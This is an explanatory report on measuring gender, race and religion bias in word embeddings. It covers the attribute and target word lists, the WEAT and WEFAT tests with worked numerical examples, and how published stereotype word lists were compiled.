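# Attribute words and target words in research on gender, race and religion bias in word embeddings

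## Word vectors, stereotypes and the two kinds of word

A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, called a vector. Software learns the numbers from large collections of text, and words with related meanings end up with similar vectors. The vectors also reflect stereotypes in the text. In widely used embeddings, for example, "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he". Since the mid-2010s, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have tried to measure and remove these associations. Much of this work sorts words into two lists. Attribute words, such as "she", "he", "mosque" and "church", indicate a social group. Target words, such as "nurse" and "engineer", should be neutral between groups but may carry a stereotype.

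### How software learns a vector

Word vectors are based on the distributional hypothesis, an idea from linguists of the 1950s that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate it in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the word "ongchoi". Someone who has never seen the word but reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice can guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in similar sentences.

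The simplest way to program this is to count, for each word, how often every other word appears within, say, four words on either side. In counts from Wikipedia that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, "pie" occurs 442 times near "cherry" and 5 times near "information", while "computer" occurs twice near "cherry" and 3,325 times near "information". Each word's row of counts is already a vector, but an unwieldy one, because it has an entry for every word in the vocabulary and most entries are zero.

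Word2vec, a software package from 2013, produces much shorter vectors, usually of a few hundred numbers. Its skip-gram method gives every word a random vector and then works through the text, adjusting the vectors as it goes. When it reaches the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam", it treats "apricot" and "jam" as a true pair of neighbours and draws some random words, perhaps "Tolstoy" and "matrix", to serve as false ones. It then changes the vector *w* of "apricot" as follows:

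$$w_{new} = w + \eta\,[1-\sigma(c_{pos}\cdot w)]\,c_{pos} - \eta\sum_i \sigma(c_{neg,i}\cdot w)\,c_{neg,i}$$

Here *c* with the subscript *pos* is the vector of the true neighbour, each *c* with the subscript *neg* is the vector of a false one, and η sets the size of the step. The dot between two vectors stands for the dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The function σ converts that sum into a number between 0 and 1, which is the program's current estimate of the probability that the two words are real neighbours. The step moves "apricot" towards "jam" and away from "Tolstoy" and "matrix", and it moves further where the estimate was further off. The neighbours' vectors shift in the same way. Over millions of such steps, two words that have the same neighbours move in the same directions, so they end up close together even if they never appear side by side.

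This procedure does not distinguish between neighbouring words that reflect a word's meaning and those that reflect custom or prejudice. If writers use "nurse" among much the same words as "she" and "woman", the three words get similar vectors, just as "ongchoi" and "spinach" do.

Simple counts of word pairs can run counter to stereotypes. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because people tend not to state what they take for granted. A program that only counted word pairs would therefore rate "nurse" as more male than "quarterback". The embedding they studied still placed "nurse" on the female side. They attribute this to training that draws on a word's wider pattern of use. Embeddings can also exaggerate the gender associations in a text, and Jurafsky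 and Martin cite several studies in which gendered terms were more gendered in the embedding than in the statistics of the text behind it.

### Static and contextual embeddings

Word2vec gives each word one vector, whatever sentence the word later appears in. So does GloVe, another widely used method, which works from co-occurrence statistics for the whole collection of text. Such embeddings are called static, and they combine all the senses of a word in one vector. This matters for bias research because a word can be gendered in one sense and neutral in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of "nursing", which is neutral when it means the profession but gendered when it means breastfeeding.

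A contextual embedding gives a word a new vector in each sentence. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, does this by passing each word through a stack of layers in which the surrounding words alter its vector. "Nursing" in a hospital advertisement therefore has a different vector from "nursing" in a guide for new parents. In *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) point out that the same word can show an unfair bias in some contexts and not in others. They also note that the large version of BERT has 340 million parameters, which makes it hard to tell which ones are responsible. Static embeddings, which give each word a single vector, are much easier to inspect, and researchers developed most of the early measurement and debiasing methods on them.

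Much of the practical use of embeddings is now in search, where models generally turn a whole passage into one vector. The search system stores a vector for every document, converts the user's query into a vector in the same space, and returns the documents with the nearest vectors. *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025) describes a family of these models that IBM built for business search, with vectors of 384 or 768 numbers. Other developers start from large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Evaluating Embedding Models and Pipeline Optimization for AI Search Quality* (2025) includes Qwen3-Embedding, a series based on Alibaba's Qwen language models, with up to 8 billion parameters and vectors of up to 4,096 numbers.

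Stereotypes in a search system's word vectors can change how it ranks people. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) imagined a search for a computer science doctoral student in a directory where two pages differ only in the names John and Mary. If the embedding places computing terms closer to male names, the search engine ranks John's page higher. There is now evidence of something similar for race. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites a 2024 audit by Wilson and Caliskan of embedding-based résumé search, which found that the systems favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons and put Black men at the greatest disadvantage.

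### Cosine similarity and projection

To say that one word is "closer" to another requires a measure. The raw dot product favours long vectors, and in vectors made of counts frequent words have long ones. Researchers therefore usually divide by the lengths, which gives the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If only the Wikipedia counts for "pie" and "computer" are used, the vectors are (442, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3325) for "information". The dot product of "cherry" and "information" is 442 × 5 + 2 × 3325 = 8,860. Their lengths are about 442 and 3,325, so the cosine is roughly 0.006. For "digital" and "information" it is 1.00 to two decimal places, because the two vectors point in almost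 the same direction. The vector for "information" is about twice as long as the one for "digital", but length does not affect the cosine.

Projection measures how much of a vector lies along a chosen direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "she" is (0.6, 0.8), "he" is (−0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" is (0.28, 0.96). All three have length 1. Subtracting "he" from "she" gives (1.2, 0), and scaling that to length 1 gives the gender direction *g* = (1, 0). The dot product of "nurse" with *g* is 0.28, so the projection of "nurse" on the gender direction is (0.28, 0). Subtracting this projection from "nurse" leaves (0, 0.96), which has the same cosine, 0.8, with "she" as with "he". Debiasing by projection replaces the original vector with this remainder.

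The two measures are closely related. In the example, "nurse" has a cosine of 0.936 with "she" and 0.600 with "he", a gap of 0.336. That gap equals the size of the projection, 0.28, times the distance between "she" and "he", 1.2. The same holds for any vectors of length 1, because *w*·she − *w*·he equals *w*·(she − he). Comparing cosines with two words and projecting on the difference between those words therefore measure the same quantity on different scales. The results can differ once the lists contain many words that can be combined in more than one way.

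Bolukbasi and colleagues applied the projection to a 300-dimensional word2vec embedding trained on Google News articles. Among occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest towards "he". To see whether people held the same stereotypes, the team asked ten US crowd workers about each occupation. The workers' ratings correlated moderately with the projections, with a rank correlation of 0.51. Projecting the same occupations in a GloVe embedding of web text gave a higher correlation, 0.81, with the word2vec results, so the pattern is not limited to one program or one collection of news articles.

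### Which words may keep the group

If "mother" is added to the invented example at (0.8, 0.6), its projection on the gender direction is 0.8, almost three times that of "nurse". Anyone removing the largest gender components first would start with "mother", which would damage the embedding because being female is part of the word's meaning.

The same problem shows up in the arithmetic that made word vectors famous. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the same steps lead from "computer programmer" to "homemaker". (Analogies of this kind are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the nearest vector is usually one of the three input words or a variant of it, and the program has to exclude those before it gives an answer.) In both pairs, the difference between the vectors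 is roughly parallel to "man" minus "woman". The first pair reflects a definition and the second a stereotype, but the direction and length of the difference do not distinguish the two.

Kaneko and Bollegala divide words into two lists. For gender, their attribute words are sets of feminine words ("she", "woman", "her") and masculine words ("he", "man", "him"), and their target words are terms such as occupations that "we expect to be gender neutral". A debiased model should preserve the information in sentences that contain attribute words and remove the discriminatory part from sentences that contain target words. That expectation of neutrality is a view about how occupations ought to relate to gender, and someone has to hold it before the method can be applied.

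Whether an association is false is a poor test of whether it is a stereotype. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, compared the gender association of 50 occupation words in a GloVe embedding with the percentage of women in each occupation, taken from 2015 US labour statistics, and found a correlation of 0.90. On that evidence, the female association of "nurse" largely reflects who works as a nurse, but it may still do harm when a program uses it to rank applicants. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use "bias" for any prior information, harmful or not, and "prejudice" for bias that people can identify only by its bad consequences. They argue that no purely algorithmic procedure can eliminate prejudice, because recognising it takes knowledge of a particular society.

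Bolukbasi and colleagues grant that accurate associations, such as a link between "computer programmer" and "he", might be useful statistics in some applications, but they still recommend erring on the side of neutrality because of the risk of amplifying discrimination. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues are warier of removing associations and would rather have systems compensate for prejudice. This disagreement depends largely on what the vectors are for. Jurafsky and Martin describe work by Garg and colleagues, who trained embeddings on texts from across the twentieth century and found that the cosines between occupation words and women's names tracked women's share of those occupations. Neutralising these associations would destroy evidence for a historian, though the same associations are a fault in a résumé search engine.

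The same division applies to race and religion. For race, the attribute words are often first names. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that typically European American names were more strongly associated with pleasant words such as "love" and "peace", relative to unpleasant words such as "jail" and "poverty", than typically African American names were. The names may still signal a group, but the pleasant and unpleasant words are the targets and should be no closer to one set of names than to the other. For religion, the attribute words could be "mosque" and "church", with "violent" as the target. "Mosque" should stay close to "imam", and "church" to "priest", but "violent" should be no closer to "mosque" than to "church".

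Which list a word belongs on depends on the kind of bias being studied. "Rabbi" would be an attribute word in a study of religion, but its status is unclear in a study of gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention it, along with "beard" and "estrogen", when they concede that the choice of neutral words is "partly subjective". They used a classifier to separate gender-specific words from neutral ones, but they trained it on a list that people had checked by hand.

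The labels vary between papers too. This report always uses "attribute words" for the words that signal a group and "target words" for the words that ought to be neutral, even when a source reverses them. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, for example, call first names "targets" and pleasant words "attributes".

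## How the Word Embedding Association Test measures a stereotype

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is among the most widely used measures of stereotypes in word vectors. It adapts the Implicit Association Test, a psychology experiment, and takes the terms "target" and "attribute" from it.

### Sorting words against the clock

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures how strongly people associate two ideas by timing them while they sort words. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) introduced it in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*. In the first step of one version, participants sorted first names, pressing a left-hand key for names common among Black Americans, such as "Latonya", and a right-hand key for names common among White Americans, such as "Meredith". In the second step, they used the same keys to sort pleasant words ("lucky", left) from unpleasant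 ones ("poison", right). The third step alternated names and words, with Black names and pleasant words sharing the left key. The fourth step swapped the keys for the names. The fifth alternated names and words again, now with White names and pleasant words sharing a key. Someone who associates pleasant things more readily with White names than with Black names should be faster in the fifth step than in the third.

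Greenwald and colleagues called the two groups of names "target concepts" and the scale from pleasant to unpleasant the "attribute". They first tried the test on associations that nearly everyone shares. Thirty-two students at the University of Washington sorted names of flowers and insects along with pleasant and unpleasant words. On average, the students answered about 167 milliseconds faster when flowers shared a key with pleasant words than when insects did.

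The researchers turned this gap into an effect size by taking the logarithm of the response times, calculating each student's difference between the two pairings, and dividing the average difference by the standard deviation of those differences across students. The effect size was 0.234 / 0.173, or 1.35, for flowers and insects, and 1.66 for musical instruments and weapons. Psychologists conventionally treat 0.8 as a large effect.

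The scores also varied with the participants' ethnicity. In a second experiment, Korean American students were on average faster when Korean surnames shared a key with pleasant words, and Japanese American students when Japanese surnames did.

### From reaction times to cosines

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) adapted this design to word vectors in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in *Science* after a 2016 preprint. In the IAT, a fast response suggests that a person links two ideas. WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, and a high cosine suggests that two words are linked in the text used to train the embedding.

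WEAT compares how two lists of words, X and Y, relate to two other lists, A and B. X and Y must be the same length. Caliskan and colleagues used lists rather than single words because many words have several meanings, which makes comparing just two words unreliable.

Suppose X contains "engineer" and "programmer", Y contains "nurse" and "librarian", A contains "he" and "man", and B contains "she" and "woman". The following cosines are invented:

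| | he | man | she | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| programmer | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| nurse | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| librarian | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The calculation begins by giving each occupation *w* a score, which is its average cosine with list A minus its average cosine with list B:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

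"Engineer" has an average cosine of 0.325 with the male words and 0.175 with the female words, so it scores +0.15. A positive score means the occupation is closer to the male words. "Programmer" scores +0.05, "nurse" −0.20 and "librarian" −0.10.

The link between cosines and projection for "she" and "he" also holds for whole lists. *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, part of the documentation for the Responsibly software toolkit, derives the general result that when vectors have length 1, the score equals the dot product of the occupation's vector and the vector found by subtracting the average of B from the average of A.

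WEAT then compares X with Y. Its test statistic, s(X,Y,A,B), is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y. In the example, this is 0.20 − (−0.30) = 0.50. With averages instead of sums, the difference is 0.10 − (−0.15) = 0.25.

#### The effect size

Whether 0.25 is a lot depends on how much the scores vary among the occupations. The effect size *d* therefore divides the difference of means by the standard deviation of all the scores in X and Y together:

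$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\sigma_{X\cup Y}}$$

The bars mark the average scores of the words in X and in Y, and σ is the standard deviation of all their scores. The four scores have a population standard deviation of 0.1346, so *d* is about 1.86. This standard deviation divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of words. The sample standard deviation divides by one less than the number of words, which gives 0.1555 and a *d* of 1.61.

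Caliskan and colleagues do not specify whether they mean the sample or the population standard deviation, and later researchers differ. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies the sample version. In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) calculate an effect size of about 1.93 from scores of 0.5, 0.3, −0.6 and −0.3. The population version gives 1.92 and the sample version 1.66, so they evidently used the population version. The choice matters little for long lists, since the two results differ by less than 1% when X and Y together contain 64 words.

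With the population standard deviation, *d* cannot exceed 2, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues mention in a footnote to the preprint. It reaches 2 when every word in X has one score and every word in Y has another, because the standard deviation is then half the gap between the two scores. Any variation within a list makes the standard deviation larger relative to the gap between the lists' means, which lowers *d*.

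So *d* measures the gap between the two lists' mean scores relative to the spread of the scores, not the size of the gap alone. The difference of means is 0.85 in Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's example and 0.25 for the four occupations, yet the effect sizes are almost the same. Dividing every score in either example by ten would leave *d* unchanged.

#### The permutation test

The p-value addresses whether a difference this large could arise by chance if the division into X and Y had nothing to do with gender. To find out, a program pools the words in X and Y, splits them into two equal lists in every possible way, and recalculates the test statistic for each split:

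$$p=\frac{\text{number of splits with }T_i>T}{N}$$

Here *T* is the test statistic for the original lists, *Tᵢ* is the statistic for the *i*th split, and *N* is the number of possible splits. The six possible splits of the four occupations have test statistics of 0.50, 0.20, 0, 0, −0.20 and −0.50, and the original split has the highest. The formula counts only splits with a higher statistic than the original, so it gives p = 0. But Caliskan and colleagues also describe p in words, as the chance of an "observed (or greater)" difference. If ties count, the original split is included and p is 1/6.

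With so few words, no result could be significant at the usual 5% level once ties count. Longer lists remove this problem because they allow more splits. Eight words each in X and Y allow 12,870 splits, and 25 words each allow about 126 trillion, too many for a program to check one by one.

*Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), which applies WEAT across languages, keeps the strict comparison but replaces the sums in the test statistic with averages, so that X and Y can have different lengths. This change doesn't affect p when the lists are the same length.

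The test is one-sided, so the order of the lists matters. If X held "nurse" and "librarian" and Y held "engineer" and "programmer", *d* would be −1.86. Five of the six splits would then score higher than the original, so p would be 0.83. A negative *d* means that the association runs in the opposite direction, and *Global Voices, Local Biases* treats a negative *d* with a p above 0.95 as significant in that direction. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) uses p as a second measure of separation, where 0 means perfect separation in line with the stereotype, 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation in the opposite direction.

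A p-value near 0.5 does not show that an embedding is unbiased. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that WEAT can confirm that a stereotype exists but cannot prove its absence.

### The ten original tests

Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on a pretrained GloVe embedding, built from 840 billion words of web text. They took their word lists from earlier psychological studies, choosing studies of attitudes found across society that had lists of words available rather than pictures. They later repeated the tests on the word2vec embedding of Google News articles. The table gives the effect sizes for both embeddings.

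| X and Y | A and B | Words in each of X, Y | Words in each of A, B | *d*, GloVe | *d*, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 25 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 25 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 25 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| The same groups, names from a résumé study | Pleasant, unpleasant | 16 | 25 | 1.50 | 1.24 |
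| The same names from the résumé study | Pleasant, unpleasant (shorter lists) | 16 | 8 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 8 | 8 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Maths, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 8 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 8 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 6 | 7 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 8 | 8 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

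The list sizes are those for GloVe. Some differ for word2vec, because the researchers dropped any word that an embedding lacked.

All ten GloVe results were in the expected direction, with p-values below 0.02. The tests with flowers and musical instruments served as a check, since few people would dispute that flowers are more pleasant than insects. The largest effect, 1.81, was for male names such as "John" and female names such as "Amy", compared on their association with career words such as "salary" and family words such as "wedding". This is close to the maximum of 2, so the career and family words separated the male names from the female names almost completely.

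The names in the fourth and fifth rows come from an experiment on hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the applicants' names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. Caliskan and colleagues found that the European American names were also closer to pleasant words, and took this as further evidence that implicit bias helps to explain the employers' behaviour. This evidence is indirect, because it depends on treating a name's closeness to words like "love" and "peace" in web text as a proxy for an employer's willingness to interview someone with that name.

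The word2vec results show how much *d* can depend on the embedding. Most of the gender results barely changed, but the effect for the longer lists of African American and European American names fell from 1.41 to 0.58, and the effect for young and old people's names disappeared. Caliskan and colleagues attribute this kind of difference to the smaller Google News collection (about 100 billion words), in which many of the names are rare and their vectors therefore less reliable. Even for GloVe, they had to drop some African American names that were too rare, and they dropped an equal number of European American names at random.

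"Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases" stresses that WEAT reproduced every human association it tested, and suggests that all implicit human biases may be reflected in the statistics of language. The ten tests are limited evidence for that broader claim, because eight of them repeat associations that psychologists had already found with the IAT, and the other two use names from a hiring experiment. The results show that WEAT detects known stereotypes, but they give little indication of how often it would report one where none exists.

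### Why the numbers differ in meaning from the human ones

Caliskan and colleagues reported human effect sizes beside their own. In an online IAT with about 39,000 participants, the effect for male and female names with career and family words was 0.72, compared with 1.81 in GloVe. For science and the arts, a laboratory study with 91 participants found 1.47, compared with 1.24 in GloVe. These figures alone do not show that the embedding is more than twice as biased as the public about careers and slightly less biased about science.

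The researchers warn against interpreting WEAT effect sizes as if they were IAT effect sizes. The IAT effect size divides by variation among people, while the WEAT effect size divides by variation among words, because an embedding has no participants. In the preprint, they compare WEAT to measuring the average association of everyone who wrote the text, with no way to see how the writers differed from one another or how one writer varied from day to day. The IAT could distinguish Korean American students from Japanese American ones, but an embedding trained on both groups' writing would give a single figure for the mixture. The writers are also not a representative sample of any population. The usual labels for small, medium and large effects, which psychologists apply to studies of people, therefore do not carry over to WEAT.

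### Occupations and labour statistics

WEAT compares whole lists, so it cannot show whether "nurse" is more female than "librarian" to the extent that nurses are more often women. For questions like this Caliskan and colleagues devised a companion, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), which gives every word its own normalised score:

$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\operatorname{std}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

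A word's WEFAT score is its single-word WEAT score divided by the standard deviation of its cosines with the words in A and B. In the invented example, "engineer" has cosines of 0.45, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.25 with the four gender words. Their standard deviation is 0.127, so the WEFAT score for "engineer" is 0.15 / 0.127, or 1.18. The score for "nurse" is −0.20 / 0.125, or −1.6. A linear regression then tests how well these scores predict a fact about each word.

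This method produced the 0.90 correlation with women's share of 50 occupations. Many job titles in the official statistics have more than one word, but the embedding has vectors only for single words. The researchers therefore shortened titles where they could, such as "chemical engineer" to "engineer", and dropped the rest. As a result, some of the 50 words cover a broader group of workers than the original titles did.

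They also applied WEFAT to 50 first names that both men and women use, such as "Kelly" and "Jordan". The scores had a 0.84 correlation with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 US census. Some names, such as "Will", are also ordinary words, and a static embedding has only one vector for both uses. The researchers therefore removed the fifth of candidate names whose vectors were furthest from the average vector of all the names.

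WEAT requires someone to decide in advance which occupations are stereotypically male or female in order to fill X and Y. WEFAT does not require that decision, but it can only be used where there is a measurable fact to compare the scores with, such as a census figure. There is no such fact for how pleasant a name should be.

### Which words are the targets?

Caliskan and colleagues call X and Y the target words and A and B the attribute words. In the example that introduces their method, the targets are occupations such as "programmer" and "nurse", and the attributes are gender words such as "man" and "woman". In their race tests, the targets are first names, so the words that signal a social group are attributes in the introductory example but targets in the race tests.

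The inconsistency goes back to the IAT. Greenwald and colleagues used "target concept" for the thing they wanted to learn about and "attribute" for the scale on which they measured it, whether or not the words named a social group. Five of the ten original WEAT tests have the group words in X and Y: three use European American and African American names, one uses male and female names, and one uses young and old people's names. The maths and science tests have the group words in A and B. The other three tests have no group words.

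Later researchers adopted both usages. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* follows the maths test, using words such as "algebra" and "poetry" as targets and male and female terms as attributes. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) also uses stereotypically male and female jobs as targets, and adds that "physician" should be as close to "woman" as to "man". *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) describes attribute sets more broadly, as terms specific to one gender, religion or race.

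The opposite usage is at least as common. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, use people's names as targets and ordinary lower-case words as attributes. Schlender and Spanakis (2020), in *'Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness'*, define target sets as containing identity terms, such as "church" and "Bible", and attribute sets as containing topics that ought not to be linked to any one religion. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) uses male and female words as targets and career and family words as attributes.

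The letters used for the word lists also differ between papers. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) calls gender words attributes, as in the maths test, but labels them X and Y, so matching its formulas to the original ones by letter would put the lists in the wrong places. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak avoid some of the confusion by calling the group words "protected words", though they still use "attributes" for the stereotypes. They use the same names when they discuss MAC, a score for several groups at once.

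### What changes when the lists trade places

If the labels were the only difference, a reader could simply translate them. But the formulas treat X and Y differently from A and B, so it matters which lists go where. The difference of means is not affected. Written out in full, it combines four average cosines:

$$\overline{\cos}(X,A)-\overline{\cos}(X,B)-\overline{\cos}(Y,A)+\overline{\cos}(Y,B)$$

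Each term is the average over all pairs with one word from each list. In the example the sum is 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.185 + 0.335 = 0.25. Exchanging X with A and Y with B gives:

$$\overline{\cos}(A,X)-\overline{\cos}(A,Y)-\overline{\cos}(B,X)+\overline{\cos}(B,Y)$$

The cosine of "nurse" with "she" is the same as the cosine of "she" with "nurse", so these are the same four averages. The middle two have swapped places, but both are subtracted, so the total is still 0.25.

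The same result follows from the form in which Swinger and colleagues write the test. If all vectors have length 1 and a bar marks the average vector of a list, the difference of means is a single dot product:

$$(\bar X-\bar Y)\cdot(\bar A-\bar B)$$

WEAT takes the dot product of two directions, one from Y to X (here from nursing and librarianship towards engineering and programming) and one from female to male. The result measures how closely the two directions agree and is the same whichever comes first. Swinger and colleagues also point out that a large result can arise because X is close to A, because Y is close to B, or because either is unusually far from the opposite list. Readers cannot tell which from the total alone.

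The effect size does change, because its denominator is the standard deviation of the scores of the words in X and Y. When the gender words are in X and Y, each gets a score from its column in the table of cosines. "He" has an average cosine of 0.425 with "engineer" and "programmer" and 0.125 with "nurse" and "librarian", so it scores +0.30. "Man" scores −0.07, "she" −0.22 and "woman" −0.05. In these invented numbers, the stereotype comes mostly from the pronouns and hardly at all from the nouns. The scores are therefore more spread out, with a population standard deviation of 0.191 instead of 0.135, and *d* falls from 1.86 to 1.31.

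The permutation test also changes, because it now reshuffles gender words instead of occupations. The observed statistic is still 0.50, but grouping "he" with "woman" and "man" with "she" produces 0.54. Because one of the six splits exceeds the observed value, p rises from 0 to 1/6 by the strict formula. If ties count, p is 1/3. Putting occupations in X and Y tests whether gender words separate the two kinds of job, while swapping in the gender words tests whether the jobs separate male words from female ones. The cosines in the table clearly support the first separation and give much weaker support for the second.

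The original test statistic also depends on the length of the lists. It is a sum over X and Y, so it equals the difference of means multiplied by the number of words in X. In the race test with 32 names and 25 pleasant words, swapping the target and attribute lists would shrink the statistic by more than a fifth, even if the vectors stayed the same.

The target and attribute words are sometimes swapped in published work. To test science and the arts, Caliskan and colleagues put the subject words in X and Y and the gender words in A and B. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) gives an example with female and male terms in X and Y, and art and science terms in A and B. The two arrangements would generally produce different effect sizes, even with the same words and vectors.

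The original paper contains both versions of the permutation test. Its formula reshuffles the words in X and Y, but its text describes "a random permutation of the attribute words", which are the words in A and B. For the four occupations and four gender words in the example, reshuffling X and Y gives a p of 0, and reshuffling A and B gives 1/3.

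## Choosing the word lists and deciding which words should be neutral

WEAT returns an effect size for any four lists of words, even lists unrelated to prejudice, so whether the result is evidence of a stereotype depends on the words. Most researchers reuse published lists, which originally came from a small number of psychology experiments, dictionary definitions and studies of stereotypes in the United States.

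### Where the words come from

Gender is the easiest case, because English has many pairs of words that differ mainly in gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten: three pairs of pronouns (she/he, her/his and herself/himself), two of relatives (mother/father and daughter/son), the first names Mary and John, and the general pairs woman/man, girl/boy, female/male and gal/guy. To check these pairs, they asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress" and "menswear", or by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". They kept the 50 male and 50 female words suggested most often in each category, and counted how often each word was closer to the pair member of the same gender.

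The pair "she" and "he" sorted 92% of the definitional words correctly and 89% of the stereotypical ones. For eight of the ten pairs, the two figures differed by no more than seven percentage points. "Mary" and "John" did better on the stereotypical words (87%) than on the definitional ones (75%). The pairs therefore detect gender associations well but do little to distinguish definitions from stereotypes.

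Few male/female word pairs differ only in gender, so the difference between their vectors includes other things too. "Man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and people can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one. In a pair such as actor/actress, the male word is the default and can refer to a woman, while the female word is marked and refers only to women.

For race, researchers often use first names. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Waseem and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 79 papers on language technology that deal with race or racism. Eleven used lists of names from earlier work, most often the African American and European American names from WEAT. Some of the WEAT names come from the résumé experiment and the rest from Greenwald and colleagues, who had introductory psychology students judge which names were more likely to belong to White Americans.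 The students made those judgements in the 1990s or earlier, and they still influence which names this research treats as Black or White.

*Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Lim and colleagues, 2019) compiles word lists for comparing two gender groups, three racial groups and three religious groups. It organises the attribute words in tuples, with one word per group. The table summarises the lists, which Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak reprint in full.

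| | Attribute words | Target words, by the group they stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Seven pairs, including he/she, son/daughter, male/female and uncle/aunt | Men: manager, programmer, soldier, janitor and 8 others. Women: secretary, nurse, homemaker, librarian and 9 others |
| Race | Three tuples of labels for people, such as black/caucasian/asian and black/white/asian, and two of continents: africa/america/asia and africa/europe/asia | Black: criminal, homeless, musician, runner, slave. Asian: doctor, engineer, laborer, teacher. White: executive, farmer, hillbilly, leader, manager, redneck |
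| Religion | The faiths (judaism/christianity/islam), their followers (jew/christian/muslim), their places of worship (synagogue/church/mosque), their scriptures (torah/bible/quran) and their clergy (rabbi/priest/imam) | Jews: cheap, greedy, hairy, liberal. Christians: conservative, familial, judgemental. Muslims: dirty, terrorist, uneducated, violent |

Manzini and colleagues took the gender words from earlier embedding research and drew on writing about American society for the race and religion words. Some of that writing is directly about stereotypes, such as a 2005 study that compared stereotypes of minority managers with the stereotype of a successful manager. Less obvious sources include a 1995 article on how African American adolescents use music emotionally and Jim Goad's *The Redneck Manifesto*, a book for general readers about poor White Americans. One of the two sources on Jews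 is a 1971 article about ethnic slurs.

The team trained its embeddings on Reddit posts by users in the United States, so the lists and the text at least concern the same country. They warn that the lists may not apply to other countries or cultures, and that some terms "may be subjective".

### Implicit and explicit specifications

Two opposed word lists can leave it unclear which bias a researcher means. *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing* (Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes two ways of specifying a bias. An implicit specification consists only of two opposed sets of words, and an explicit specification adds one or more reference sets.

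An implicit specification might consist of a set of science words ("physics", "chemistry", "experiment") and a set of arts words ("poetry", "dance", "drama"). Readers who know this research will think of gender, but the two sets could also differ in how closely text associates them with wealth or age. Adding male words, female words or both as a reference makes the specification explicit. WEAT always needs an explicit specification because its formula compares two lists with two others.

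According to Lauscher and colleagues, most existing debiasing methods work from implicit specifications. For gender, the opposed sets are usually group words such as "he" and "she", and the method removes the difference between them from other words without using a list of stereotypes. It can therefore remove stereotypes that nobody thought to list, but it may also remove differences that have nothing to do with prejudice. An explicit specification is narrower and makes clear which association the researcher objects to.

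Some methods require matched pairs of words, such as man/woman and father/mother. Lauscher and colleagues found this too restrictive and paired every word in one set with every word in the other, so two sets of eight words yield 64 differences instead of eight. They expected the larger number to give a more reliable direction. If the sets contain family words, however, some pairs, such as "grandfather" and "daughter", differ in age as well as gender.

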